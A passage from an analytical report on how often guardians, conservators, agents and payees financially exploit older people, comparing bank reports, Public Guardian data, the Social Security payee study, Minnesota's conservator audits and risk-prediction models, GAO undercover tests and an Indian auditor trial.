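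The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that the 2017 reports may cover less than 2 percent of actual incidents. It applied a prevalence rate of 5.2 percent, from a national survey, to 71 million Americans aged 60 or over, which gives more than 3.5 million victims. That survey measured exploitation by relatives and caregivers, whereas many of the bank reports concern scams by strangers, so the share of family thefts that banks report is probably even smaller. The New York rate of 2.7 percent would give about 1.9 million victims, and the reports would then equal about 3 percent of them. An earlier report on the New York survey estimated that agencies serving victims heard of 1 in 44 cases of financial abuse.

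FinCEN's *Elder Financial Exploitation* (2024) covers the latest full set of reports, the 155,415 that financial firms filed between June 2022 and June 2023, involving about $27 billion. About 80 percent concerned scams by strangers, and 20 percent concerned theft by someone the older person knew. Adult children were the suspects in nearly 40 percent of the thefts, and professional caregivers were the next most common suspects. The analysis has no separate figure for fiduciaries, though some of those children must have held powers of attorney.

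The growth in reports is weak evidence that abuse has grown. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau counted 62,014 reports in 2020, about the same as in 2017. The later total of 155,415 is two and a half times as large, but it follows a June 2022 FinCEN advisory that asked banks to report this kind of exploitation and gave them a key term to use. Two banks filed a third of those reports. If either changed its software or retrained its staff, the national count could change by thousands with no change in the amount of abuse.

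The two analyses differ on whether strangers or people the victim knew took more money. In the earlier one, strangers took much less. In the later one, the median amount was $33,499 for scams and $23,762 for theft by a trusted person. The difference may be due to method. FinCEN's later analysis included attempted transactions, which inflate the figures for scams that a bank blocked, while the earlier analysis counted only money that the older person lost. The mix of firms filing reports also changed, with money transmitters filing 43 percent of the earlier reports, often about small payments to scammers, but only 15 percent of the later ones.

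The $27 billion total has the same weakness, and it can also include duplicates and transfers between a person's own accounts. AARP, a membership organisation for older Americans, estimated in 2023 that exploitation costs older people $28.3 billion a year. The two figures are similar but don't confirm each other, because the first adds up suspicious transactions and the second estimates losses, including unreported ones. Older estimates range from $2.9 billion to $36.5 billion a year, largely because researchers used different definitions. None of these totals includes a separate figure for fiduciaries. Taking 7 percent of a total wouldn't provide one, because 7 percent is a share of reports and fiduciaries' cases involve larger sums.

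A bank that files a report has not necessarily alerted anyone who can stop the theft. Only 28 percent of the reports in the 2019 analysis mentioned that the firm had also told a local, state or federal authority. Many police forces cannot search the FinCEN database directly, and nobody notifies them when a bank files. Filing may therefore raise the chance of detection in the deterrence formula while the chance that somebody acts stays low. Suspicious activity lasted about four months on average, and more than six when the suspect was a relative.

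### Investigations in England and Wales

No American agency keeps a national list of powers of attorney. In England and Wales, an agent cannot use a lasting power of attorney until the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG), a government agency, has registered it. The OPG also supervises deputies, the equivalent of conservators, and investigates concerns about both agents and deputies. According to the *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), the register held 10.6 million powers in March 2026, and there were 64,456 deputyships.

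The Office received 13,183 concerns in the year to March 2026, 17 percent more than the year before. It accepted 3,645 for investigation and directed the rest to other services. It closed 2,982 investigations. About 390 of these, or 13 percent, led to action in the Court of Protection, which handles these cases. Another 5 percent ended in a milder remedy, such as requiring the agent to submit fresh accounts after a few months.

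Dividing 390 by 10.6 million gives about 4 court actions a year for every 100,000 registered powers. This low rate does not measure how common abuse is. Most of the registered powers may belong to people who still manage their own affairs, and one person can register two, one for money and one for health. A better denominator would be the number of people whose agents are acting for them, which the Office does not publish.

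The numerator is also too small. The Office investigates when somebody raises a concern, and its powers, which cover people who may lack capacity, end when the person dies. Jean Elbert's family discovered the alleged thefts from her accounts only after her death, which would have been too late for the Office to investigate. Most of the alleged victims of the New Jersey ring had no immediate family, so there might have been no one to raise a concern.

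The other 82 percent of closed investigations required no further action. This category combines cases with no evidence of wrongdoing and cases in which the investigation itself solved the problem, so it does not show that four in five complaints were false. In one case, a care home had served an eviction notice because a resident's agents had not paid the fees. Investigators found that the relatives had not misused money but could not decide whether to sell the house, and the Office helped them arrange to defer the payment. The 13 percent figure is also a poor measure of theft, since some court actions concern bad care.

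Changes in the Office's practice also alter the counts. Investigations rose from 2,849 to 3,647 in the year to March 2024, according to the Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2023 to 2024*. In the latest year concerns rose, but the Office accepted slightly fewer for investigation, partly because it screened them more strictly. It now also writes to agents about unpaid care home fees instead of opening a full investigation. It has cut its published figure for investigations closed in 2024–25 from 3,465 to 2,959 after finding that staff had counted old cases. Investigations took 198 working days on average, against a target of 70, and 3,224 were still open at the end of March. If complicated thefts take longest to investigate, they will be underrepresented among closed cases.

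### Two misuse rates for one programme

The Social Security Administration reported that less than 0.01 percent of representative payees misused benefits. Congress ordered a study in 2004, and the agency commissioned one from an independent committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and policy. The resulting report, *Improving the Social Security Representative Payee Program* (2007), puts the rate at about 0.2 percent, at least twenty times higher.

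The official rate was low partly because the agency's methods were unlikely to detect misuse. Its inspector general occasionally audited a random sample of about 250 payees and apparently never found a case. If 0.2 percent of payees misuse benefits, a perfect audit of 275 payees, the number in the 2005 review, would find no cases 58 percent of the time. An auditor would need a sample of about 1,500 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Finding none in 275 is compatible with any rate up to about 1 percent.

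Staff also had reasons not to record misuse. Documenting a typical case took at least ten hours, and no one encouraged them to do it. Many believed that the inspector general would not pursue cases below about $20,000. The National Research Council found that staff often wrote instead that they had found a "more suitable" payee, or classified the money as an overpayment. The former payee's record then contained no sign of misuse. Some payees looked for offices that kept poor records.

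Payees' yearly accounting forms did little to correct this. Reviewers approved a form from a payee who had received $26,102 and reported spending more than $60,000. Another payee wrote that her father, the beneficiary, had given her at least $40,000 of a $70,687 lump sum for her debts and a house. The committee considered this clear misuse, but the agency had not labelled her or any other payee in that sample as a misuser.

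The official rate also had a problem with its denominator. In March 2005 the agency's records listed 11,464 misusers among 14.3 million payees, according to an appendix published by the National Academies, the Council's parent body. Averaged over the 13 years since the records began in 1992, that is about 880 misusers a year, or 0.006 percent of the payees listed. But only about 5.3 million payees were serving at any one time, so the 14.3 million must include many who had stopped. Dividing by the 5.3 million gives about 0.017 percent, nearly three times as much, and that still excludes any misuse that staff failed to record.

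To look for misuse, the committee first had interviewers question more than 5,000 payees and about 2,500 of the people they served. Almost 95 percent of the beneficiaries said they were satisfied with their payee, though payees often helped to arrange these interviews. The committee then scored the payees on characteristics it thought might be associated with misuse. The National Academies' press summary, *Most Social Security 'Representative Payees' Perform Duties Well* (2007), lists living apart from the beneficiary, moving often and having a felony conviction among those that proved relevant. Teams of one auditor and one social scientist studied the agency's financial data on high-scoring payees and interviewed those payees again.

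The committee selected 99 cases and could use 76. It classified 16 as misuse and 17 as possible misuse. It estimated that more than 40,000 payees nationally had many of the same characteristics, and that investigating them would probably uncover about 7,000 misusers and another 7,000 possible ones. Dividing 7,000 by the 3.5 million payees in the study population gives the 0.2 percent. Including the possible cases would raise the rate to 0.4 percent.

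Like the agency's figure, 0.2 percent is probably too low, because it assumes that none of the other 3.46 million payees misuses funds. If 1 in 200 of them did, that would add about 17,000 misusers and raise the total rate to 0.7 percent. The committee did not audit a sample of low-scoring payees in the same way, so its method cannot set an upper limit. The estimate for the high-risk group is also rough, since 16 cases out of 76 is consistent with a rate of about 12 to 30 percent.

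By law, the study also left out organisations that charge fees or serve 50 or more people, and individuals who serve 15 or more. It would therefore have missed the managers at the Alaska agency, who stole from at least 78 clients. More than half of the people with payees were children, so 0.2 percent is not a rate for older people. The agency's definition of misuse covers only money that a payee spends on somebody else. It excludes unwise spending on the beneficiary, so it might also exclude an overpriced care contract.

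### What it would take to get a rate

The main figures from these sources range from about 4 in 100,000 to 20 in 100, but they measure such different things that an average would be meaningless. The table compares them as measures of how often fiduciaries abuse older people.

| Source | Figure | Denominator | Who is missed | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | 2.7% exploited in a year | New Yorkers aged 60 or over | People with cognitive impairment or in institutions | Too high because it counts all exploiters; too low for people who have fiduciaries |
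| Australian Institute of Family Studies | 13% abused | People with an active power of attorney | People in residential care; probably those with dementia | Too high because it counts all abuse by anyone; the comparison flatters the document |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 7% involve a fiduciary | Bank reports | Thefts that banks did not notice or report | Probably too low as a share; not a rate of abuse |
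| FinCEN | 20% are theft by a known person | Bank reports | The same; fiduciaries not separated | Probably too low as a share; not a rate of abuse |
| Office of the Public Guardian | 4 court actions per 100,000 a year | Registered powers | Victims for whom nobody raises a concern | Far too low |
| National Research Council | 0.2% misuse | 3.5 million payees of all beneficiaries | Misusers outside the high-risk group; larger organisations | Too low |

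A court system could measure the rate directly by choosing guardianships at random and checking each accounting against statements sent by the bank. If 2 percent of guardians stole and the check found every theft, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 thieves, and the estimate would usually fall between 1 and 3 percent. That is precise enough to distinguish a 2 percent rate from a 10 percent one. Official tallies of known thefts, such as the yearly counts that Japan publishes, cannot measure the rate because they include only detected cases. Audits of suspicious files cannot measure it either, unless courts also check some ordinary files.

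The 14 states that can count their guardianships could probably draw such a sample now. Officials in other states would first have to compile a list of cases. A random check on agents would be harder in the United States, because most powers of attorney are kept at home or in a lawyer's office. England and Wales already have a list of powers of attorney, with 10.6 million entries, but the Public Guardian's investigators would need authority to examine agents nobody has complained about.

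## Court audits and automated warning signs

Minnesota's court system audits every new conservator's first accounting and many of the later ones, which comes fairly close to the random check that would show how often conservators steal. The auditors grade what they find, and researchers have used those grades to study what judges do about suspected losses and to test whether software can predict them.

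### One conservator in three counties

In 2005 officials in one Minnesota county found that a professional conservator had exploited her clients. They did not know that she was doing the same in two other counties. Boyko, who had managed the state's audit programme for four years, described the case in 2016 in *Written Testimony to the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*. According to Hubert (2012), in *Protecting the Assets of Our Most Vulnerable in Minnesota*, the conservator, Teri Hauge, was a lawyer whose licence had been suspended since 1995. Ramsey County sought her discharge from its cases in 2006 after its own audits found discrepancies, but nobody had a reliable way to warn the rest of the state. In 2010 state prosecutors charged her in Rice County with stealing nearly $69,000 from ten people. Boyko, Holt and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation Guide for Modernizing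 Conservatorship Monitoring* that a court later found her guilty of theft in several cases.

Ramsey County responded by building an online accounting system in 2005, for about $40,000. At the time, conservators elsewhere in Minnesota filed on paper, sometimes with boxes of receipts. Staff in some counties checked the receipts, while those in others only checked the totals with an adding machine. Some counties excused conservators of small estates from filing at all. The state's Judicial Council, which sets policy for the courts, required the online system for every accounting filed from January 2011. A better version, MyMNConservator, replaced it in April 2014. Conservators, or agents they choose, enter every transaction, and in 2015 their 5,575 filings covered $909 million in assets.

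Online filing did not help much on its own. Hubert surveyed court staff who used the first version. They found it easy to use but not very different from paper for examining accountings. It saved them arithmetic, but most still had no training in auditing. The Judicial Council therefore created a central team, the Conservator Account Auditing Program, which started work in 2012 and had ten auditors by 2016, seven of them full time.

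The auditors work outside the local courts, so they don't depend on the judge whose conservators they check, but they still work for the same court system. New Mexico's courts arranged for the State Auditor, who is outside the judiciary, to audit conservators to avoid any conflict of interest.

### What an audit adds

Courts use the word "review" for several different things. The National Center for State Courts distinguishes checking that an accounting arrived on time, briefly checking whether it is complete and reasonable, and auditing it in full. Few American courts have specialised staff for any of this.

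Suppose Dale, as Lorna's conservator, transfers $6,000 of her money to himself and enters it as roof repairs. A clerk who logs filings will record that his accounting arrived on time. A judge who reads it will find the repair and its price plausible. A Minnesota auditor will ask for the bank statement and the roofer's invoice, and the statement will show that the money went to Dale. He could invent an invoice, but Minnesota's auditors have caught conservators doing so, including one who faked a bill for a prepaid burial account. The conservator also supplies the bank statements, however, so someone who alters those, as Oveross allegedly did in California, might still go undetected.

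Audits took about ten hours on average at first and eight by 2015, ranging from one hour for tidy records to more than forty for complicated ones. At eight hours each, auditing all 5,575 filings from 2015 would take 44,600 hours, or the work of about 25 full-time auditors. The team could not audit every filing, so it began with first accountings above $3,000 and then every fourth one, because a conservator who learns the rules in the first year will probably make fewer mistakes later. The Minnesota Judicial Branch now audits all first accountings, and later ones above $10,000 at regular intervals. A separate unit compares smaller accounts, and those that fall between audits, with financial statements in a less detailed review. Judges and court staff can refer any case for a full audit. Even with these limits, the team expected 135 new audits a month in 2015 and could finish 100, so the backlog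 would have grown by 420 a year without more staff.

A dishonest conservator can also use the schedule to predict when he will be audited. If Dale behaves well for a year and passes his first audit, he can probably expect three years of lighter checks. Money he takes during those years and reports as spending might never face a full audit, because the next one concentrates on the transactions of its own year. Referrals and spot checks are harder for him to predict. Once auditors find a problem in one case, they can spot-check the conservator's other clients in any county, which closes the gap that Hauge used.

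Auditors also treat professional conservators differently. In 2015 two auditors spent two months visiting them and checking several clients' accounts together. This was meant to save time, but it could also expose a professional who uses one client's money to cover another's loss, if the auditors compare every balance as of the same date.

### Fourteen, twelve or eight percent

Auditors give each accounting a level. The shares below are for January to October 2016.

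| Level | What the auditor found | Share in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No issues | 17% |
| 2 | Minor errors, such as expenses in the wrong category | 48% |
| 3 | Several accounting problems, such as a wrong balance or missing income, but no suspected loss | 23% |
| 4 | Suspected loss, loans from the protected person, mixed funds, or spending that was unapproved or not in the person's interest | 12% |

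In 2017 the team added Level 5 for conservators who supply no documents or refuse to cooperate.

Some Level 4 cases look very bad. One man with a brain injury, living in a nursing home, was apparently paying for nail salons and women's clothes, and another resident without a driving licence had bought a Ford pickup with expensive accessories. But Level 4 also covers a daughter who makes her mother's usual Christmas gifts a little larger and forgets to ask the judge. A Level 4 finding is a suspicion that needs a hearing, not proof of theft. Level 4 also leaves out any theft the auditor did not notice, so its rate could be higher or lower than the true rate of theft.

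The published rates differ:

| Rate | Audits | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 14% | Up to July 2015 | Concerns of loss, improper loans or spending, mixed funds |
| 8% | 1,302 in the first 17 months of MyMNConservator, from April 2014 | Level 4 |
| 12% | January to October 2016 | Level 4 |
| About 8% | 680 reports from November 2016 to October 2017 | Level 4 |

The 14 percent figure comes from an award announcement, the Minnesota Judicial Branch's *Minnesota's conservator auditing program earns national award, recognition* (2015). It apparently goes back to the start of the programme in 2012, when many conservators were having their first real audit, so a high rate is not surprising. The announcement mentions mixed funds without an exception, but auditors normally put them at Level 3 when the conservator is the person's spouse or parent. The 14 percent may therefore include a few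 cases that the other figures leave out.

The drop from 12 to 8 percent is harder to explain. At 12 percent, about 82 of the 680 later audits would have been Level 4 instead of about 54, and chance alone rarely produces a gap that large. Level 5 may explain part of the drop. Before 2017, auditors considered a failure to answer requests when they gave a Level 4, but from then on they could use the new level instead. The 680 audits may also be an incomplete set, since a team that can finish 100 a month should complete about 1,200 in a year.

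These four figures do not fall steadily, so they are not evidence that audits deter theft. Each total also combines first accountings, periodic audits and cases referred by worried court staff, in proportions that change. A separate rate for first accountings would be the most useful, because it would cover nearly every new conservator, whether or not anyone suspects them, although some thieves may wait longer than a year before stealing.

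### What judges did with the findings

In *Conservator Exploitation in Minnesota*, a 2018 study for the National Center for State Courts, Uekert, Pogach and colleagues consider these audits inherently better than the cursory reviews typical elsewhere. They followed 139 Level 4 cases that were audited between June 2012 and November 2015 and had recorded court outcomes. They counted a case as exploitation if prosecutors filed charges, a judge found a monetary loss or ordered repayment, or the conservator repaid money without an order.

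By that definition, 31 of the 139 cases, or 22 percent, were exploitation. The other 108 may also include some exploitation. In 22 of them, the protected person died before the hearing or soon after it, and the court closed the case without finding a loss. In 11, the court never scheduled a hearing even though the person was still alive. In most of the remaining 75, a judge presumably heard the explanation and found no loss. Judge Jamie Anderson, who oversaw conservatorships in Hennepin County, told the Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, in 2016 that most problems came from misunderstandings rather than intentional wrongdoing.

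Relatives were the conservators in 24 of the 31 exploitation cases (77 percent) and in 71 percent of all Level 4 cases. About two thirds of Minnesota's conservators are relatives, and with only 31 cases the difference could easily be chance, so the study gives little reason to think that relatives steal more often than professionals. Half of the victims were under 65.

Judges took action on an audit in 28 cases and removed the conservator in 20 of them. Eighteen cases led to repayment, four through a mediated settlement. The total due was $555,952. Insurers' bonds covered $275,279 of it, although only 14 of the 31 conservators had a bond. When the researchers collected their data, 61 percent of the total had reached the protected persons. If the insurers had paid in full by then, bonds had restored more of the money than orders against the conservators, who had repaid about $64,000 of the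 remaining $281,000, or 23 percent.

Prosecutions were rare. Only one person in the sample, an employee of a professional conservator, was charged under Minnesota's law on financial exploitation, and the employer, not an auditor, discovered that theft. Audits have sometimes led to charges, however. The Star Tribune reported that auditors in St. Louis County noticed that spending from a brain-injured man's account had risen 58 percent in one year, and questioned purchases at a beachwear shop. The judge replaced his daughter as conservator and ordered her to repay $24,746, and she later received two years of probation.

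Judges' views of their own powers also affected how they responded to audit reports. The researchers interviewed six judges. A referee who specialised in these cases believed the law let the court do whatever was necessary to protect the money. Some judges with general caseloads thought they needed a lawyer or another party to bring the matter before them. Only two of Minnesota's 87 counties have specialised probate judges, so the same audit report could lead to an immediate order in one county but to no action in another until somebody filed a motion.

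The study helps estimate the weakest part of the deterrence formula, the chance that a court acts once an auditor has found a theft. If judges act on 28 of 139 findings, that chance is 0.2. If an audit is certain and the auditor has a 0.8 chance of detecting the theft, p is 0.16, and a thief would need $525,000 at stake to be deterred from taking $100,000. But many Level 4 cases are not thefts. If only 40 of the 139 were, and all 28 actions concerned those 40, the chance that a court acts on a theft is 0.7 and the required stake falls to about $79,000.

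Even the smaller stake may exceed what a relative such as Dale has to lose. Boyko mentions that some conservators repaid money soon after receiving an audit letter. The repayments help the protected person, but they also suggest that a few conservators had been borrowing from the account without interest.

This evidence is only partly independent. Boyko, who ran the audit programme, helped to write both the study and the 2019 guide. By the time she appeared a second time before the Senate committee, she was working for the National Center for State Courts (Boyko, 2018). Still, these publications include several results that are unflattering to the programme, such as the 11 cases without a hearing.

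### An attempt to predict Level 4

If software could pick out the most likely Level 4 cases, the team could spend its time on those. The online system already had some automatic red flags, based on expert opinion and anecdote. The courts promoted them in the 2015 award announcement, and Boyko told senators that they were one of the system's greatest benefits. But according to the 2019 guide, which she co-wrote, auditors did not find the original flags valuable and did not consult them. They relied on their own experience, looking for signs such as heavy shopping or frequent restaurant meals.

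The National Center for State Courts tried to derive better flags from data. According to Boyko and colleagues, analysts took the first 1,302 audits in MyMNConservator, of which 8 percent were Level 4, and turned nearly 300 data fields into more than 60 variables that might predict the audit result. They used principal component analysis, which finds overlapping variables, to reduce these to about 20. Regression models showed that 8 of the 20 had no significant predictive value, which left 12.

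Next, the analysts trained artificial neural networks on the 12 variables. They divided the audits at random into two sets of 651, trained the networks on one set and tested them on the other. The best network correctly identified 42 of the 53 Level 4 cases in the test set, or 79 percent. That figure is probably a little high, because the analysts tried 12 networks and chose the one that did best on the test data, and its result was likely due partly to luck. Even without that problem, with only 53 cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 67 to 88 percent.

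The courts wanted simple rules that a programmer could add to the accounting system, and a neural network does not provide those. The analysts therefore used a decision tree, which splits cases by one question after another, and took ten warning signs from it. Seven were kinds of spending:

- vehicles
- transport
- clothing
- dining out
- hobbies
- groceries
- other household costs

The remaining signs were the conservator's fees, the number of bank accounts, and round-number transactions. Some signs applied only in certain cases, such as when the conservator was a professional or the person lived in a care facility.

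Boyko told the Senate committee in 2016 that the signs "predictably identify accountings that would result in a level 4 audit", and that the courts would test them over the next year. The test used 680 new audit reports, again with about 8 percent at Level 4. Accountings with worse grades tended to set off more signs, with the largest increase between Level 1 and Level 2, but Level 3 accountings set off the most on average, not Level 4. The signs could distinguish neat accounts from messy ones, but not suspected losses from everything else. The Center recommended that no state program them into its system.

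Boyko and colleagues offer several reasons for the failure. Conservators typed in their own data, and one might record Social Security income monthly while another recorded it yearly. The system often lacked the protected person's age. The training data came from the system's first 17 months, when conservators were still learning to use it, and included no earlier years for comparison. The analysts also had trouble converting a complicated model into simple rules. The test is therefore better evidence about the ten signs than about the neural network, which may have kept some of its accuracy.

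The analysts trained the models to predict auditors' grades, which may have added another problem. Auditors were already watching for shopping and restaurant meals, and clothing and dining out then appeared among the ten signs. The auditors' instincts may have been right, or the models may have learned what makes auditors suspicious. A theft that auditors habitually overlook would have a low grade in the training data, so the models would learn to miss it too.

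### What an 8 percent base rate does

When only 8 percent of cases are Level 4, a program that flags no cases is right 92 percent of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure. It is more useful to know how many Level 4 cases a program catches and how many other cases it flags by mistake. Of the 651 audits in the neural network's test set, 53 were Level 4 and 598 were not. The table shows the effect of different false-alarm rates, assuming the network catches 42 of the 53.

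| Share of the 598 others flagged | False alarms | All flags | Share of flags that are really Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 72 | 58% |
| 10% | 60 | 102 | 41% |
| 20% | 120 | 162 | 26% |
| 30% | 179 | 221 | 19% |

With a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, about three in four of the program's flags are wrong. For at least half to be right, the program can wrongly flag no more than 42 of the 598 other cases, or 7 percent.

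Such a program can still be useful. By auditing only the 162 flagged cases, a quarter of the total, auditors could find 42 of the 53 Level 4 cases and save about 3,900 hours, at eight hours per audit. A random quarter would include only about 13 Level 4 cases. A flag can therefore be a good reason to audit a file, though it is poor evidence against the person who submitted it.

A larger share of flags would be wrong if the target were exploitation rather than all Level 4 cases. If 22 percent of Level 4 cases meet the researchers' definition, exploitation is present in only about 1.8 percent of audits, or roughly 12 in 651. A program that caught 9 of the 12 and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the rest would produce about 137 flags, of which only one in fifteen would be correct. A court that treated each flag as an accusation would wrongly accuse many honest guardians, and some of them would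 resign. The 1.8 percent is a minimum, since some of the 108 other cases were probably exploitation too.

### Do careful thieves keep tidy books?

Level 3 cases typically involve conservators who don't understand the job or can't keep accounts. Red flags in other states have had a similar weakness. They tend to be signs such as unpaid bills and large cash withdrawals, which the National Center for State Courts says reflect poor accounting practices and not necessarily exploitation. A niece who rounds every figure to the nearest $50 and forgets which account paid the electricity bill will trigger several of these signs without stealing anything.

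A careful thief might set off none of the warning signs. Dale can enter $412.37 for groceries as easily as $400, and divide a stolen $6,000 among categories where it looks normal. This is an inference, because the Minnesota study didn't measure how careful the thieves were, but some cases from elsewhere fit it. The North Carolina lawyer in GAO's sample filed an accounting with a precise, false bank balance, and Oveross allegedly left his payments to himself out of the accounting. Both accountings could have looked orderly.

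Other evidence points the opposite way. Many people in Minnesota's Level 4 cases were not careful at all, such as the man with the nail salon charges. Noisy data and crude rules could have produced the same failure even if every thief kept terrible books. The audit grades also cannot settle the question, since any thief whose books satisfied the auditor would be in Level 1 or 2, and the analysts would have counted that thief as honest when they trained the software.

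Comparing a conservator's accounts with her own earlier ones might work better than comparing them with other people's. If a niece always rounds her figures, the court learns nothing new from seeing her round them again, but it does learn something from a 58 percent rise in spending. Boyko and colleagues recommend research on changes within a single case. The National Center for State Courts' *Monitoring Conservatorships* describes training for court staff that includes comparing assets, expenses and budgets over time.

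### Getting the data from the bank

Another way to deal with bad data is to stop relying on the conservator for it. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) began a two-year project called Rapid Response, in which an outside financial monitor would watch conservators' accounts directly and software would alert the court to anything unusual. In 2021 the center was working with two pilot courts on real-time monitoring. Its *The need for court reform*, a page about the earlier project that produced the ten signs, mentions the pilot tests only in passing and gives no results. It is still unclear whether bank data works better than the ten signs. The center's *NCSC receives grant to expand adult guardianship support* describes a newer plan for groups of courts to study using AI to review monitoring reports.

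With direct data, a conservator could not leave out a check, alter a statement or invent a balance for an account the court was watching. But the data would not show whether a $400 purchase at a clothes shop was a winter coat for Lorna or a jacket for Dale, or what happened to cash after a withdrawal. They would also miss any account that nobody had told the court about.

Frequent checking also worsens the base-rate problem. Minnesota had about 5,600 conservatorships in 2016. Suppose that 100 of the conservators were stealing, and that software checked every account monthly, with a 1 percent chance each month of falsely flagging an honest conservator. It would produce about 660 false alerts a year. If it caught 80 of the 100 thieves, about one alert in nine would be correct. A clerk might clear most of the false alerts with a phone call, and the system would then be well worth having. If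 each false alert required an eight-hour audit, the audits would take 5,280 hours a year, the work of three auditors.

### Texas and Nashville

Most states are far from being able to try this. Minnesota offered its software to other courts for free, and Indiana, Iowa, New Mexico, Texas and Clark County, Nevada, took part in a project to adapt it. None could install it as it was. Indiana adapted the code, but Iowa's computers ran on a different operating system, New Mexico had a budget crisis, and Texas decided to build its own software. The larger obstacle was that many courts did not know how many conservatorships they had.

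Only ten of Texas's 254 counties have specialised probate courts, which must have investigators and auditors. In November 2015 the state's Office of Court Administration began sending specialists, free of charge, to review the files of other courts. According to a 2019 report, they had reviewed 30,416 cases in 38 counties and recommended closing 18,819 of them, or 62 percent, which left 11,597 active guardianships. Overall, 41 percent of the cases were missing required reports. By October 2020 the specialists had found that 4,548 people under guardianship had died without the court's knowledge.

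These are failures of the most basic review, checking that a report arrived, and they don't measure how much money anyone took. A missing report may mean theft, or just a relative who lost the form. But auditors can't check an accounting that nobody filed, and a guardian could keep drawing on a client's estate if the court doesn't know the client has died. Small counties also struggled to follow up the cases that the specialists gave them. In 2019 Texas added a programme whose staff audit accountings as well as review files.

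The Nashville Office of Conservatorship Management in Tennessee covers about 2,700 conservatorships and 400 guardianships, with $123.5 million under conservators' control. Its *How have we helped?* lists 108 conservators removed or replaced, more than $500,000 in misappropriated funds, and 71 conservatorships that the courts ended after the office took action. The office wrote the list to advertise its own work, and the list is undated and gives no period for these totals, so a yearly rate cannot be calculated. The figure of 108 is high for one city compared with the 20 removals in the Minnesota study, but it may cover many more years and many reasons other than money. The office has also made about 1,000 home visits, which an auditor working from bank statements does not do.

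### Money audited, care not

Home visits matter because even a perfect accounting shows little about how someone is living. A Minnesota auditor can confirm from bank statements that a conservator paid Lorna's nursing home $7,500 a month, but not whether the staff feed her properly or whether she wanted to be there. In Minnesota, the guardian is responsible for those matters, not the conservator.

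In April 2025, the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor reported in *Guardianship of Adults* (2025) that oversight of this other half of the system was inadequate. Its evaluators examined a sample of 62 court files, surveyed judges, and analysed 245 complaints. Guardians in the files often sent required reports late and faced few consequences. Although the courts could total the assets managed by conservators, they had no reliable statewide data on who was under guardianship or who the guardians were. They relied heavily on outsiders, including the people under guardianship, to report problems. The evaluation excluded conservatorship, so it did not assess the audit programme.

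Minnesota does not require guardians to take any training. The courts offer an optional 23-minute video, the Star Tribune reported. A grant-funded pilot programme handled complaints, but it had a backlog. According to the Minnesota Judicial Branch's complaint form, the programme's staff cannot remove or discipline a guardian. They can only pass what they learn to a judge.

Part of the difference is practical. An auditor can check financial records remotely, but someone has to visit and talk to the person to judge their care. The Hauge case and the thefts before it also drew attention to money. In their reply to the evaluators, the chief justice and the state court administrator agreed with many of the recommendations, but argued that some of the work was not the courts' responsibility unless the Legislature made it so, and that some would need more funding. The conservatorship law was not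 very detailed. It required courts to establish a system for monitoring conservators, and the Judicial Council based the audit programme on that requirement.

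## Undercover tests and randomised trials

Minnesota's auditors can count the problems they find but not the ones they miss. An undercover investigator can directly measure what a monitor misses by submitting an invented case with a known fault, much as Rahman's planted errors test an examiner. GAO tested the programs that certify professional guardians this way.

### Two invented guardians

For its 2010 report, GAO created two fictitious applicants. One had $30,000 of debt, a repossessed car and a credit score of 528. The other used a dead person's Social Security number. They also claimed false qualifications, such as a law degree and three years at a guardianship firm that did not exist.

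In Illinois and Nevada, the only requirement was to pass a national exam run by a private nonprofit. The nonprofit did not ask for a Social Security number, and the proctor accepted the investigators' counterfeit driving licences. The investigators studied and passed. In New York they took a seven-hour course with no test, then sent the courts a form with their Social Security numbers, which nobody checked. In North Carolina, where certification is voluntary, the guardianship association gave both applicants an exam, asked only one of them for photo identification, and sent them badges two weeks later. Both applicants became certified in New York and North Carolina and met the requirements in Illinois and Nevada.

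GAO chose four states where it expected to succeed. Of the 13 states with certification schemes, it avoided the six that took fingerprints, which could have exposed its investigators, and any that required several days of training or offered no exam between December 2009 and May 2010. That left at most seven states. The result shows that the four schemes could be fooled at the time, but it can't be used to estimate how often certification fails in general.

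The test also stopped before any judge appointed the applicants. A judge might have asked more questions, and an insurer might have refused to bond the applicant with bad credit. A refusal would not necessarily have stopped the appointment, since courts do not always require a bond, as one of GAO's 20 closed cases showed.

The test also cannot show that stricter screening would reduce theft. In a later report, GAO recommended criminal background checks but warned that they may not be reliable, according to the trade magazine Financial Advisor. Many people who abuse older adults are never charged, and a check may miss a conviction in another state.

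### No trial of guardian monitoring

Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of any method of monitoring guardians. *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nearly four decades of literature and concluded that strategies against abuse by guardians "have not yet been evaluated empirically". Its open questions include which monitoring practices best detect abuse and which safeguards best prevent it. The evidence on fraud control in general is not much stronger. Prenzler (2020) reviewed 19 counter-fraud projects and found that most evaluations compared one group before and after a change, often over a year or less.

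Without a randomised trial, it is hard to separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of whatever led a court to adopt it. A county may start auditing after a scandal, and thefts might then fall because the worst conservator is gone. A randomised trial assigns the new monitoring by lottery, so a large difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the monitoring.

Economists have run randomised trials on pollution auditors in India and road builders in Indonesia. In both, someone had something to hide and a monitor might have gone along with it. The researchers also independently measured what had actually happened, which nobody has done for a large random sample of guardianships.

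### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose its auditor and paid them directly. The auditor had to visit three times a year, measure pollution in the wastewater and boiler chimney, and report to the factory and the state regulator.

To prevent cheating, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, stopped a firm from auditing the same factory more than three years running, and could disqualify an auditor for a false report. But a factory that disliked an honest auditor could hire another one, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimated that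 a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Working with the regulator, the economists ran a two-year trial covering all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

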